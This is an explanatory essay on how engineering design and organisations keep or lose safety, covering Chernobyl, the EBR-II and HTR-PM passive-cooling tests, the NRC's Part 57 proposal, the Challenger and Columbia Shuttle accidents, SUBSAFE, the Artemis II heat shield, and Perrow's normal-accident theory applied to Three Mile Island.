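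The surge was so fast because of a threshold that engineers call one dollar of reactivity. Fewer than 1% of a reactor's neutrons appear late, some of them many seconds after a nucleus splits. Below one dollar, the chain reaction needs these late neutrons to keep going, so the power changes slowly enough to control. Above one dollar, it no longer has to wait for them. Suppose each generation of neutrons lasts a thousandth of a second and is 0.5% larger than the one before. After one second, the power has multiplied by:

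1.005¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 150

The control rods at Chernobyl took about 18 seconds to insert fully. Boiling away all the cooling water could add between four and five dollars of reactivity, and above one dollar the power rises too fast for such slow rods to stop it. After the accident, Soviet engineers installed permanent neutron absorbers in their other reactors of this type and enriched the fuel to compensate, which cut the figure to about 0.7 dollars. The richer fuel costs more, but boiling alone can no longer push the core past the one-dollar threshold.

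### Cutting the cooling at EBR-II

On April 3, 1986, twenty-three days before the Chernobyl accident, engineers in Idaho deliberately cut the cooling of a running reactor, Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II). The small reactor produced 62.5 MW of heat and sat in a pool of liquid sodium. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes two trials that day, both started at or near full power.

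In the first test, the engineers bypassed the automatic shutdown that would normally follow a loss of coolant flow, then cut the power to the main pumps. The pumps coasted to a stop in about 95 seconds. The core heated up and expanded, so more neutrons escaped without splitting atoms, and the power fell. Chang, Mohr and colleagues report in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II* that the temperature peaked after about 90 seconds and then dropped well below that level. The fuel was undamaged, and natural circulation of the sodium carried off the remaining heat.

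In the second trial, the engineers left the main pumps running but stopped the loop that took heat away from the pool. The result was easy to predict. Raising EBR-II from zero to full power took 0.30 dollars of reactivity, because the warming fuel cancelled that much. When the power fell again, the fuel cooled and the 0.30 dollars came back. Each degree Celsius of warming in the sodium entering the core removed about 0.0072 dollars. The power should therefore have reached zero after the incoming sodium had warmed by:

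0.30 ÷ 0.0072 ≈ 42°C

The sodium did warm by about 42°C, and the temperature at the top of the core never rose above its starting value. (Planchon and colleagues print 0.0022 dollars per degree Celsius, but their Fahrenheit figure converts to 0.0072, and Chang and colleagues also give about 0.007.)

The calculation also shows why the fuel mattered. EBR-II's metal alloy fuel conducted heat so well that it ran only a little hotter than the sodium. The more common oxide fuel runs much hotter, so it adds more reactivity as it cools, and the sodium has to warm further to cancel it. Planchon and colleagues say a core with oxide fuel tends to respond much less favorably.

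Lyman objects that the engineers had prepared the reactor to succeed. Its pumps would normally have coasted to a stop in about 50 seconds, but the engineers changed the controls to keep them turning longer. A longer coastdown keeps the fuel much cooler. For one full-power test with a 300-second coastdown and the auxiliary pump off, Planchon and colleagues predicted a peak temperature of 672°C in the fuel's metal cladding. For the test with a 95-second coastdown and the auxiliary pump running on a battery, they predicted a peak of 802°C. Because that exceeded the normal limit of 715°C, they first had to show in furnace and reactor tests that the fuel could briefly withstand it. No full-power test used the pumps' normal coastdown with the auxiliary pump off.

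Planchon and colleagues reply that a new plant can have heavier pumps that coast for as long as the designers choose, and that engineers can repeat the tests there. Both points are fair, but as Lyman says, a pump can also seize and stop immediately. As a precaution, the EBR-II engineers themselves kept a separate automatic shutdown ready in case the core got too hot.

The experimenters also disconnected the motors that moved the control rods, because a rod withdrawn by mistake could have overpowered the negative feedback. The tests therefore show nothing about accidents that begin with a surge of reactivity. Idaho National Laboratory's *Integral Fast Reactor Safety Demonstration* wrongly claims that the tests simulated the failures "that caused core meltdowns at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island", since Chernobyl was an accident of this kind. Chang and colleagues acknowledged the gap and proposed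 closing it by applying Kletz's first principle. If the control rods hold back very little reactivity, pulling them out cannot raise the power to an unsafe level.

Large cores have a further problem, because boiling sodium can raise their power, much as boiling water did at Chernobyl. When sodium boils, it slows neutrons less, and the faster neutrons split plutonium more effectively. In a small core, many of them escape instead. Lyman reports that the proposed PRISM reactor, about eight times as powerful as EBR-II, would gain reactivity if its sodium boiled. Its designers rely on keeping the sodium below its boiling point of almost 900°C. Negative feedback helps to do this, but it might not be enough to protect the core if the sodium did boil.

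### Cutting the cooling at a Chinese power station

EBR-II was an experimental reactor. The first comparable tests at a commercial plant took place at the HTR-PM in Shidao Bay, eastern China, where two reactors share one turbine. Their fuel is a heap of graphite balls, each about the size of a billiard ball and containing roughly 12,000 grains of uranium oxide. Hard layers of carbon and silicon carbide around each grain hold in the fission products up to about 1,620°C. Helium carries the heat away.

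The designers made decay heat manageable by spreading it out. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* reports that each cubic meter of the core produces about 3.2 MW, roughly a thirtieth as much as in a common water-cooled reactor. Soon after a shutdown, each cubic meter therefore has about a thirtieth as much decay heat to lose. That heat can pass without pumps through the graphite and the steel vessel to a cooling system outside.

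Engineers at Tsinghua University tested two reactors, one on August 23, 2023, and the other on September 1. While each reactor was producing 200 MW of heat, they closed off the steam generators and switched off the power supply, which stopped the helium blowers and the pumps that fed water to the steam generators. Both reactors cooled down without an emergency cooling system. Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, calls the tests the first confirmation that inherently safe reactors exist on a commercial scale.

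*The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by Germany's reactor safety institute, GRS, is more careful. It says the HTR-PM has "inherently safe characteristics" but is not an inherently safe reactor, because the tests ruled out only one kind of accident. The engineers tested each reactor at 80% of its 250 MW design power. The control rods went in as usual, and the helium stayed under controlled pressure. GRS says simple calculations show that passive cooling would also be enough after a helium leak, but the tests did not include one.

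The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports how the agency stopped all the gas circulators of a 30 MW test reactor at full power and deliberately kept the control rods out. Within 15 minutes, negative feedback had cut the power almost to zero. About 14 hours later, as the core cooled and its xenon decayed, the chain reaction started again and settled at about 1.2% of full power. The fuel stayed far below its limit. But water-cooled panels around the vessel still had to remove the heat, and somebody would eventually have had to insert the rods to stop the chain reaction permanently.

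### The hazards that new designs bring

Cooling a reactor with sodium instead of water avoids high pressure, but sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. A sodium fire at Japan's Monju reactor in 1995 began a shutdown of more than two decades, and the owner is now dismantling the plant. Designers have responded with leak detectors, fire suppression and a second sodium loop between the radioactive sodium and the steam system. These are the kind of added safeguards Kletz wanted to make unnecessary. Molten lead would remove the fire hazard, but Lyman points out that it corrodes steel.

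Helium does not burn or corrode anything, but air or water would attack the hot graphite if either replaced the helium. GRS says that a serious flow of air would require two simultaneous leaks, one letting air in and the other letting hot gas out, as in a chimney, and considers this unlikely. That judgement assumes the leaks are independent, but an earthquake might cause both. Water is the more difficult problem. The steam generator runs at a higher pressure than the helium, so a broken tube would push steam towards the core, where it would also add reactivity. The designers therefore put the steam generator lower than the core and added ways to isolate it and release its pressure.

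The two sides disagree most about containment. The HTR-PM has no pressure-tight building like those around most water-cooled reactors. Its designers rely on the coated fuel grains to hold the fission products, and on filters to catch what gets out. If the grains work as intended, the plant is safe without an expensive building, and the choice is reasonable. But the belief that a serious release cannot happen also depends on the grains, so an error about them would defeat both protections. The Union of Concerned Scientists has recommended leak-tight containment, emergency diesel generators and active emergency cooling for the first units of two American designs, one cooled by sodium and one using coated fuel. That seems sensible for a prototype, and regulators could relax the requirement for later units if the first ones performed well.

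Passive equipment can fail as well. Rising warm air pushes much less hard than a fan, so debris in a duct or unusually hot weather matters more. *Study on the Influence of Ambient Temperature and RPV Temperature* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) examines how the outside air temperature affects the HTR-PM's cooling system. Some systems are also passive only after a valve has moved. Reactor 1 at Fukushima had a cooling system that circulated water by gravity, but its valves closed when the plant lost power. A reviewer should therefore ask what conditions a passive system needs to start, and whether the accident itself could remove them.

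### A legal limit on the size of the hazard

The NRC has proposed writing Kletz's first principle into law. Its draft rule, Part 57, would offer faster licensing to microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. According to National Law Review, an accident at a qualifying reactor must not expose anyone at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation, and the reactor may contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium. A large power reactor holds 80 to 100 metric tons of uranium.

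The new condition is much stricter than the older American rules, which allow a calculated dose of 25 rem in two hours at the edge of a large reactor's exclusion area. In return, the plant would have no emergency planning zone and no resident inspector, and NRC's *Proposed Part 57* says permits could cover sites within population centers. The agency expects to issue licenses in 6 to 12 months. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that these reactors have "very simple safety cases" with little complex equipment to activate, according to Exchange Monitor.

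The dose condition is sound in principle, because a reactor that cannot release much radioactive material needs less protection. However, applicants could calculate the dose from either of two accidents. A maximum *hypothetical* accident is a deliberately pessimistic case that covers everything worse than the designers expect, while a maximum *credible* accident leaves out whatever the applicant considers physically unrealistic. Using the first limits the hazard itself, but using the second relies on someone's judgment of what can happen, which is where earlier risk assessments went wrong.

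The fuel limit is easier to check but less closely related to the danger. Fresh uranium is only slightly radioactive, and the decay heat just after shutdown depends on how much power the reactor was producing. If two reactors each held 10 tonnes of fuel, one running at 250 MW would have 25 times the decay heat of one running at 10 MW. A single HTR-PM reactor contains about 3 tonnes of uranium and would easily pass this test. Devanney complains in *Part 57* that the NRC never defines which risks count as "comparable" to a microreactor's, although qualifying would give a company a big advantage. The NRC asked for comments on replacing the fuel limit with a measure of performance, which would be an improvement.

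Part 57 is still a proposal. The NRC published it on May 1, 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), and took comments until June 15. FedScoop reported that the agency has finalized a different rule, on reusing test data from government reactors, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the president's executive order.

### What spaceflight can change

Engineers cannot remove the energy needed to put a crew in orbit, but they can choose the propellant. Many spacecraft use a hydrazine compound and nitrogen tetroxide. These ignite on contact, so the engine needs no igniter and is simple and reliable, but both chemicals are poisonous. In 1975 nitrogen tetroxide fumes got into an Apollo cabin during descent and put three astronauts in hospital. Methane and liquid oxygen are much less toxic, but they need an igniter, and the oxygen slowly boils away. This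 makes them a poor choice for a capsule that must be ready to fire its engines after months at a space station.

Changing a system's layout can remove some hazards. The Shuttle's orbiter hung beside the fuel tank, so foam that came off the tank could hit it, and NASA spent years trying to make the foam stick. The older layout, with the capsule at the top of the rocket, never had this problem because the foam falls away from the crew.

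Designers can also reduce the amount of propellant near the crew by sending heavy cargo on a separate rocket. A Soyuz rocket weighs about 310 tonnes at liftoff and carries three people, or roughly 100 tonnes per person. The Shuttle weighed about 2,000 tonnes and usually carried seven at most, or nearly 300 tonnes per person. Most of the additional propellant went to lifting a large winged vehicle and its cargo. However, a crew that travels separately can't work with the cargo on the way up or bring a satellite home, as Shuttle crews did.

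### The price of a smaller hazard

Bhopal's managers could have stopped storing the poison without losing any of their product, because making it didn't require the storage. A reactor's fission products come from the same reactions as its electricity, so a designer who wants fewer of them in one place has to accept less power there. Dong says designers usually limit each pebble-bed reactor to about 200 MW of heat to keep it inherently safe, then combine several to make the plant economic. The designers of the HTR-PM, a pebble-bed plant, reported in Power Magazine that its electricity still costs about 20% more than electricity from common water-cooled reactors. They expect mass production to close the gap. Developers who limit what an AI system can do face a similar choice between capability and safety.

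Splitting a large plant into small reactors doesn't reduce the total amount of fission products either. If twelve 250 MW reactors replaced one 3,000 MW reactor, and each had a serious accident once in 10,000 years, as the large one did, the group would have an accident about every 830 years. Each accident would release at most a twelfth as much, and the average release per year would be unchanged. The worst accident would be much smaller, though, and the harm from a large disaster can grow faster than its size. This benefit holds only if a single flood or earthquake cannot damage all twelve reactors.

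## How do organizations keep or lose the safety that was designed in?

On the night of the Bhopal leak, managers had already switched off the refrigeration unit to save money, and the flare was out of service until a piece of pipe could be replaced. The plant's designers had provided both, but the people running it had got used to working without them. Organizations often lose protections through decisions like these, which seem harmless at the time. The two Shuttle accidents are the best-documented examples, and people who have studied them still disagree about who or what was to blame.

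### The seals on Challenger

Engineers first found hot-gas damage to an O-ring in a Shuttle booster after the second flight, in November 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but this ring had lost 0.053 inches of its 0.28-inch thickness. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center and at Thiokol, which made the boosters, later calculated that the gas could not eat away more than about 0.09 inches. They tested a ring with slightly more than that missing, and it still sealed. They concluded that the damage was acceptable, and each flight that returned safely with a damaged ring seemed to confirm this. In April 1985, a ring in a related joint lost 0.171 inches. Marshall responded by formally constraining launches, but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the constraint for every flight that followed.

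NASA accepted damage in 1985 that nobody would have accepted in 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known departure from the design because it has not yet caused an accident. Poor communication between levels of NASA made it worse because senior managers heard only short summaries of the problem. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

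On the evening of January 27, 1986, the forecast for the Florida launch site was a freezing night. Thiokol's engineers recommended by teleconference that NASA wait until the joints were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest temperature at which a Shuttle had flown. Their evidence was that the worst leak past a first ring had happened on the 53°F flight, but another flight had leaked at 75°F, and they had no chart comparing damage with temperature across all the flights. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule the night before a launch, and asked whether he was supposed to wait until April.

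Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then approved the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Mulloy did not mention the argument to the officials who gave the final go-ahead.

### Rule-following or misconduct?

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position and recommended launching at Marshall's urging, to please a major customer. NASA hoped to fly 15 times that year and had already postponed this launch more than once. On this account, the managers gave in to the schedule when they knew, or should have known, that they were gambling.

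Vaughan began with a similar suspicion but changed her mind after studying the records. She argues that the managers followed the rules. Marshall's procedures required engineers to support objections with numbers, and the engineers strongly suspected a problem but had few numbers. Mulloy's superiors did not expect to hear about a dispute that people below them had settled. It is also hard to see why managers who cared so much about the schedule would knowingly risk an accident that would wreck it.

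The testimony of Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly does not fit easily with Vaughan's account. He told the commission that engineers normally had to prove it was safe to fly, but that night they had to prove it was not. If managers had demanded numbers from both sides, they would have had to postpone the launch, because nobody had numbers showing that the rings would seal at 31°F. They demanded numbers only from the engineers who opposed the launch, most likely because of the schedule. Vaughan answers that schedule pressure had been part of the job for so long that nobody felt they were choosing between the schedule and safety.

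The two accounts imply different remedies. NASA could replace a few managers if they had behaved badly, but if ordinary people following procedures had lost sight of the danger, their replacements would probably lose sight of it too.

### Columbia's foam

By 2003 most of those managers had gone, and NASA made a very similar mistake. The Shuttle's original requirements did not allow any debris to hit the orbiter, but foam from the fuel tank hit it repeatedly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how, over 22 years, managers came to treat these strikes as a maintenance issue. In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck a booster. The review before the next flight only repeated old arguments for flying, and the review before Columbia's last flight did not discuss the strike. When Columbia was already in orbit, the head of the mission management team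 looked up those arguments and called them "lousy" in an email.

Foam hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after liftoff. A team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused because the engineers had not shown that the crew was in danger, which was hard to do without pictures. The accident investigation board compared this unfavorably with the practice of organizations that require proof that an operation is safe. The engineers estimated the damage with a tool called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than anything Crater was meant to model. The people who ran Crater had recently taken over the job and did not consult their more experienced predecessors.

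The repetition supports Vaughan. The board agreed with her, but its agreement is not independent evidence, because she largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents. The board also found schedule pressure, this time to finish a section of the space station by early 2004. Pressure and normalization can easily work together, because a tight schedule gives people a reason to accept the next piece of damage, and a record of harmless damage makes accepting it seem justified.

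NASA's safety staff were in a poor position to object. The Shuttle program paid for their services and decided how much safety work it needed. One official at the Johnson Space Center both advised the program on safety and ran the supposedly independent review of its safety work. By then, 3,233 of the Shuttle's most critical items were flying under waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

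The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA needed a different structure, after considering whether to ground the Shuttle or simply improve its procedures. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, that would set engineering requirements and decide on every waiver but have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA created such an authority and later moved much of it to the agency's field centers.

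### Why organizations drift

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen tried to explain why so many organizations move towards danger without intending to. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he described work as taking place within three limits, beyond which an organization goes broke, overloads its staff or has accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid going broke, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid being overloaded. Both kinds of change tend to bring the organization closer to accidents. People notice quickly when they overspend or overwork, but they usually cannot see the accident limit until they cross it.

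Suppose a ground crew drops a two-hour inspection that prevents one disaster in 1,000 flights. Over the next 50 flights it saves 100 hours, and there is a 95% chance that nothing goes wrong as a result. If the crew drops ten such inspections, the added risk is 1 in 100 per flight. Even then, the chance of 50 flights without a disaster from this cause is about 60%:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

By that time the crew has saved 1,000 hours and has a clean record that seems to show the inspections were unnecessary.

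Rasmussen warned that defense in depth can hide the drift, because nothing visible happens when one layer stops working and the others hold. He also expected people to use up any extra safety margin, so he preferred to make the limit visible and teach people to recognize it. NASA's behavior in the 1990s fits his model well. The Shuttle program cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half, and managers stopped holding the daily meetings that regulations required during missions.

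However, the model cannot measure how far an organization is from an accident, so almost any accident fits it afterwards. Organizations that work under pressure for decades without drifting into disaster would be evidence against the model, or at least show that people can resist the drift.

### The submarine program that held its rules

The US Navy is arguably such an organization. On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England, and all 129 people aboard died. Navy investigators thought that a pipe joint had burst in the engine room and that the spray had shut down the reactor. The crew then tried to surface by blowing the water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air lines. The shipyard had earlier tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints with ultrasound. About 14% of those were substandard, but the yard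 did not test the rest.

Two months after the accident the Navy started SUBSAFE, a program with only two aims: to keep the sea out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. For every part that serves these aims, the builders must keep objective evidence, such as the test record for the steel or an image of the weld. Without that evidence the Navy does not certify the part, however good it looks. Until a submarine had its certificate, the Navy restricted how deep it could dive. The Columbia board compared the program with NASA:

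| | SUBSAFE | Shuttle program before Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a requirement | The program manager needs approval from the technical authority and the compliance office | Managers could obtain waivers more easily |
| Checking compliance | A separate central organization | Safety staff who depended on the program for money |
| Budget pressure | Relatively little | The program manager had to weigh safety against cost and schedule |
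| Learning from accidents | Extensive training on lost submarines | Informal |

The U.S. Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 21. Some of that improvement must have come from better submarines and a smaller fleet, but better technology is not the whole explanation, because the Soviet and Russian navies lost at least four nuclear submarines between 1970 and 2000. In 2005 the San Francisco, a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the inner hull held and the submarine surfaced.

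The independent checks have also failed. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines from 1985 to 2017. The program relied on such records, and nobody in it noticed for three decades. No submarine is known to have failed as a result, perhaps because the designs had enough margin.

SUBSAFE also has advantages that NASA lacks. The Navy builds many similar submarines over decades, and the program covers one kind of accident that every sailor understands. A space agency that flies a new vehicle once every few years has to decide which of its many unusual findings matter.

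### Artemis II's heat shield

The damage to Orion's heat shield on its uncrewed flight in 2022 clearly mattered. The shield for Artemis II was already on its capsule, and replacing it would have delayed the mission by at least 18 months, according to Estado de Minas' *Após retorno a 2.200 °C, escudo térmico da Orion passa por análise* (2026).

The fault in Orion's heat shield dated from a decision to make the shield easier to build. Apollo's engineers had packed the protective material, Avcoat, into a honeycomb, but Orion's engineers switched to large blocks. On the uncrewed flight, the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose again and then came down, and NASA traced the cracks in the shield to gas that built up between the two dips. Engineers had simulated this maneuver on the ground, but with much more heat than the flight produced. The extra heat made the charred layer porous enough for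 the gas to escape, so the tests falsely reassured them. After the flight, engineers ran 121 more tests, reproduced the cracking, and found that naturally porous patches of the shield had not cracked. They concluded that a crew could fly with the existing shield if the capsule took a different path.

Paul Hill's review team agreed with them about the cause. Wattles reports in *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw* that Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the team, still called Orion's "a deviant heat shield" that NASA would not have wanted to give its crew. But he supported flying because he thought NASA understood the problem.

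Charles Camarda, a heat shield researcher who flew on the first Shuttle mission after Columbia, did not think so. In January 2026, NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited him to a meeting about the shield. Camarda writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026) that Isaacman opened the meeting by saying the decision was final. Stahl reported that two critics seemed to accept the decision after this meeting, but Camarda clearly did not.

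Some of his objections are about the engineering. He says NASA's main tool for predicting cracks relied on samples a few inches wide and could not predict when pieces would break off a 16.5-foot shield, and he compares the tool with Crater. He also says the new shield was less porous than the old one. NASA's data showed that 40–45% of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first dip, before the capsule rose again. He therefore predicted that a new path "would do little" to prevent the damage.

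Other objections concern the review. Camarda says the team had no money for its own tests, its leader ruled out dissenting opinions in the report, and NASA blacked out nearly all of the published version. He is a committed critic and was not on the team, so his account of its discussions calls for some caution. But anyone can see that the pages are blacked out, which prevents outsiders from checking his other claims.

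### What the safe return showed

The capsule landed on April 10, 2026, with its crew unharmed. In October NASA (2026) reported nine places where the shield had lost charred material, compared with 103 on the earlier flight. It attributed the reduction to the change of path, though engineers were still examining samples.

Camarda's prediction about the path was therefore wrong. The comparison is good evidence for NASA's explanation of the cracks, because engineers predicted what would reduce the damage and the flight could have shown they were wrong. The evidence is even stronger if the second shield really was less porous, because it should then have cracked more.

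The crew's survival is much weaker evidence that NASA was right to fly them. Before the return, Ed Pope, a materials expert who did not take part in the investigation, told Scientific American that the mission would probably end well, though he put the chance of the shield failing between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. Even at 1 in 5, which most people would call reckless, the crew would probably have come home. A decision has to be judged by what people could have known at the time and what alternatives they had. NASA could have flown the new path without a crew first. That would have required more time and money, and Wattles quotes NASA's argument that a newly made shield would have had its own uncertainties.

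NASA handled the Artemis heat shield much better than it had handled Challenger's O-rings or Columbia's foam. It treated the damage as a fault, delayed the crewed flight and looked for the cause. For later shields, it ordered blocks that were more porous. But the installed shield and the schedule had limited its choices before the review team met. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said that flying this way was "not the right way to do things long term", according to Live Science's *There's an issue with the Artemis II heat shield*. NASA would have begun to normalize the damage if the flight's good result had persuaded it to keep using the old blocks, but Artemis III already has the new ones.

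### Who checks the checkers?

Hill also belongs to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. His experience made him an obvious choice to lead the review, but his two roles kept the panel from offering a fully separate opinion on the shield. The panel can only advise NASA. In 1985 it warned the agency not to treat the Shuttle as an operational vehicle, but NASA continued to do so, according to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*. In October 2026 the panel urged NASA to review its plans for landing on the Moon because of how much refueling the lander needs, according to SatNews' *NASA Safety Panel Urges Architecture Review Over Lunar Lander Refueling Demands* (2026).

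Independent reviewers can do more when they have their own staff and laboratories. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center, checks US Air Force launches from design to countdown and sends the Air Force a formal letter when it considers a rocket ready. The Columbia board reported that 2.9% of these launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones. The Air Force may also have chosen better-proven rockets, so the checks probably account for only part of the difference.

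The NRC has the legal power to refuse a license, but it has been losing its most experienced staff, and the White House budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Crowell told Congress that the remaining staff would at some point have to do more than they could, FedScoop reports.

The NRC's October 2026 rule on test reactors could reduce the work of licensing. It lets a company support its license application with safety findings that the Department of Energy or the military made when authorizing a demonstration reactor. The company must show how those findings meet the NRC's requirements and account for any change in the design or site. Critics told the agency that this could bypass civilian oversight, especially if some of the data are secret. The NRC answered that it would still review every application independently and that its safety standards had not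 changed.

Reusing good test data makes sense, since repeating a test does not make a reactor safer, but reusing the judgments that come with the data is harder to justify. Congress broke up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) predecessor in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the Department of Energy still promotes it. The commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* quotes the executive order behind the rule, under which NRC reviewers should look only at new risks, not those the other agencies have already addressed. That instruction is hard to reconcile with a promise of independent review, though the NRC may still keep the promise if experienced reviewers reopen any finding they doubt. Short-staffed reviewers will be tempted to accept the finding, much as NASA's safety staff accepted the program's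 analyses because they could not do their own.

### Can anyone measure safety culture in advance?

Investigators often sum up such failures as a poor safety culture. The term "safety culture" became common after international experts used it to explain the Chernobyl accident. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that make safety an organization's top priority.

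Safety culture is usually measured with surveys that ask employees whether they would report a mistake or whether managers listen to bad news. In a 2014 study, Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes compared surveys from 63 American nuclear plants with the plants' operating records. They found modest links between better survey scores and some measures of better performance. This is some evidence that the surveys detect something real, but no plant in the study had a major accident, so the study cannot show whether the surveys predict one.

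Ratings based on operating records can miss serious problems too. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin lining held back the coolant. Staff had seen the deposits from the leak for years, and the NRC had considered the plant a good performer.

Experienced observers also disagree about the same organization. Hill attended one of the reviews before Artemis II and told Stahl that it reminded him of NASA at its best. Camarda saw the behavior that had preceded both Shuttle accidents. If the capsule had broken up, investigators would surely have quoted Camarda to show that NASA's culture was bad. But blaming a bad culture does not explain an accident when the accident is the only evidence that the culture was bad. Researchers also rarely study the many organizations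 that waive requirements and never have a disaster, so they do not know how often normalized deviance is harmless.

But the diagnosis of NASA was only partly hindsight. Years before Columbia was lost, a review team reported that cost-cutting was eroding the Shuttle program's risk management, and other reviewers had called for more independent safety staff as early as 1986. Their warnings referred to facts anyone could check at the time, such as who paid the safety staff and who approved the waivers. Regulators could record such facts across many organizations, along with the age of each waiver and how often an engineer's objection led to a delay. They could then test whether these records predict near misses.

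## Are accidents inevitable in complex systems?

Independent checks and good records can help an organization notice that it is drifting towards an accident. But the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems would have accidents even if everyone who ran them did their jobs well. He developed the idea after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. He called an accident "normal" if it resulted from unforeseen interactions in a complex, tightly coupled system. He meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

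### Perrow's argument

Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Equipment, designs, procedures and operators all fail, so designers add alarms and backups, which deal with most single failures.

Small failures can also combine in ways that no designer or training course anticipated. Three Mile Island's second reactor had one or two thousand valves. The number of possible pairs among 2,000 valves is:

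2,000 × 1,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 2 million

There are also more than a billion groups of three valves. Most of these valves have no effect on each other, but engineers cannot examine every combination to find the ones that do. Perrow calls a system interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in many unplanned ways and operators have to infer its condition from indirect measurements. Parts may interact in unplanned ways because they sit close together or share a supply, for example. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a fault in the middle does not unexpectedly disturb something near the end.

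An unforeseen combination of failures may do little harm if people have time to work out what is happening. In a tightly coupled system, failures spread before anyone understands them, because processes cannot wait, steps must happen in a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.

Perrow adds that the two properties call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires fast, coordinated decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, but complexity requires the operators closest to the equipment to be free to act, because only they can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. He doubts that an organization can provide both. He concludes that accidents in such systems are inevitable, and that if one accident could kill hundreds of people, society should redesign the system, scale it back or abandon it.

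He placed many kinds of system on a chart of the two properties:

| System | Interactions | Coupling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Complex | Tight | Many linked systems, and fuel that soon overheats without cooling |
| Space mission | Complex | Tight | Many linked systems, and few chances to stop and repair them |
| Dam | Linear | Tight | Engineers can understand a failure but cannot stop it spreading |
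| University | Complex | Loose | Decisions have unexpected effects, but people can delay or reverse them |

Researchers disagree about how tightly coupled space missions are. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues say in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. The answer probably depends on the phase of flight. Nobody can pause a rocket during its ascent, but the crew of Apollo 13 had more than three days after the explosion to work out how to get home.

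### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators that carried heat away from Reactor 2. The turbine shut down, and the reactor followed within seconds, leaving only decay heat to remove. Three emergency pumps started, but no water got through because workers had left a valve closed on each of the two emergency lines after a routine test. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and the operator missed the other.

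Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the valve's control-room light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. They could have checked the temperature of the valve's drain pipe, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so those readings were unreliable.

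Cooling water was now escaping through the valve. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument showed the water level in the core, so the operators judged it by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. Steam forming in the core pushed water into this tank, so the tank's level rose while the core was losing water. Emergency pumps had automatically started injecting water at high pressure. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that could damage the system, so they cut the injection back. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off, and the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind.

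According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the local campaign group TMIA, 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the cooling system's capacity. The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Then someone who had recently arrived in the control room suspected a leak, and the operators closed a backup valve. About half the core had melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

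### Could anyone have prevented it?

In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow says that nobody could have prevented the accident. He later counted four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. They also had to decide whether to cut back the emergency cooling before they could know what kind of accident they were facing. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but that blaming "operator error" missed the fundamental causes.

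The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2001) argues in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* that ordinary management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explain the accident.

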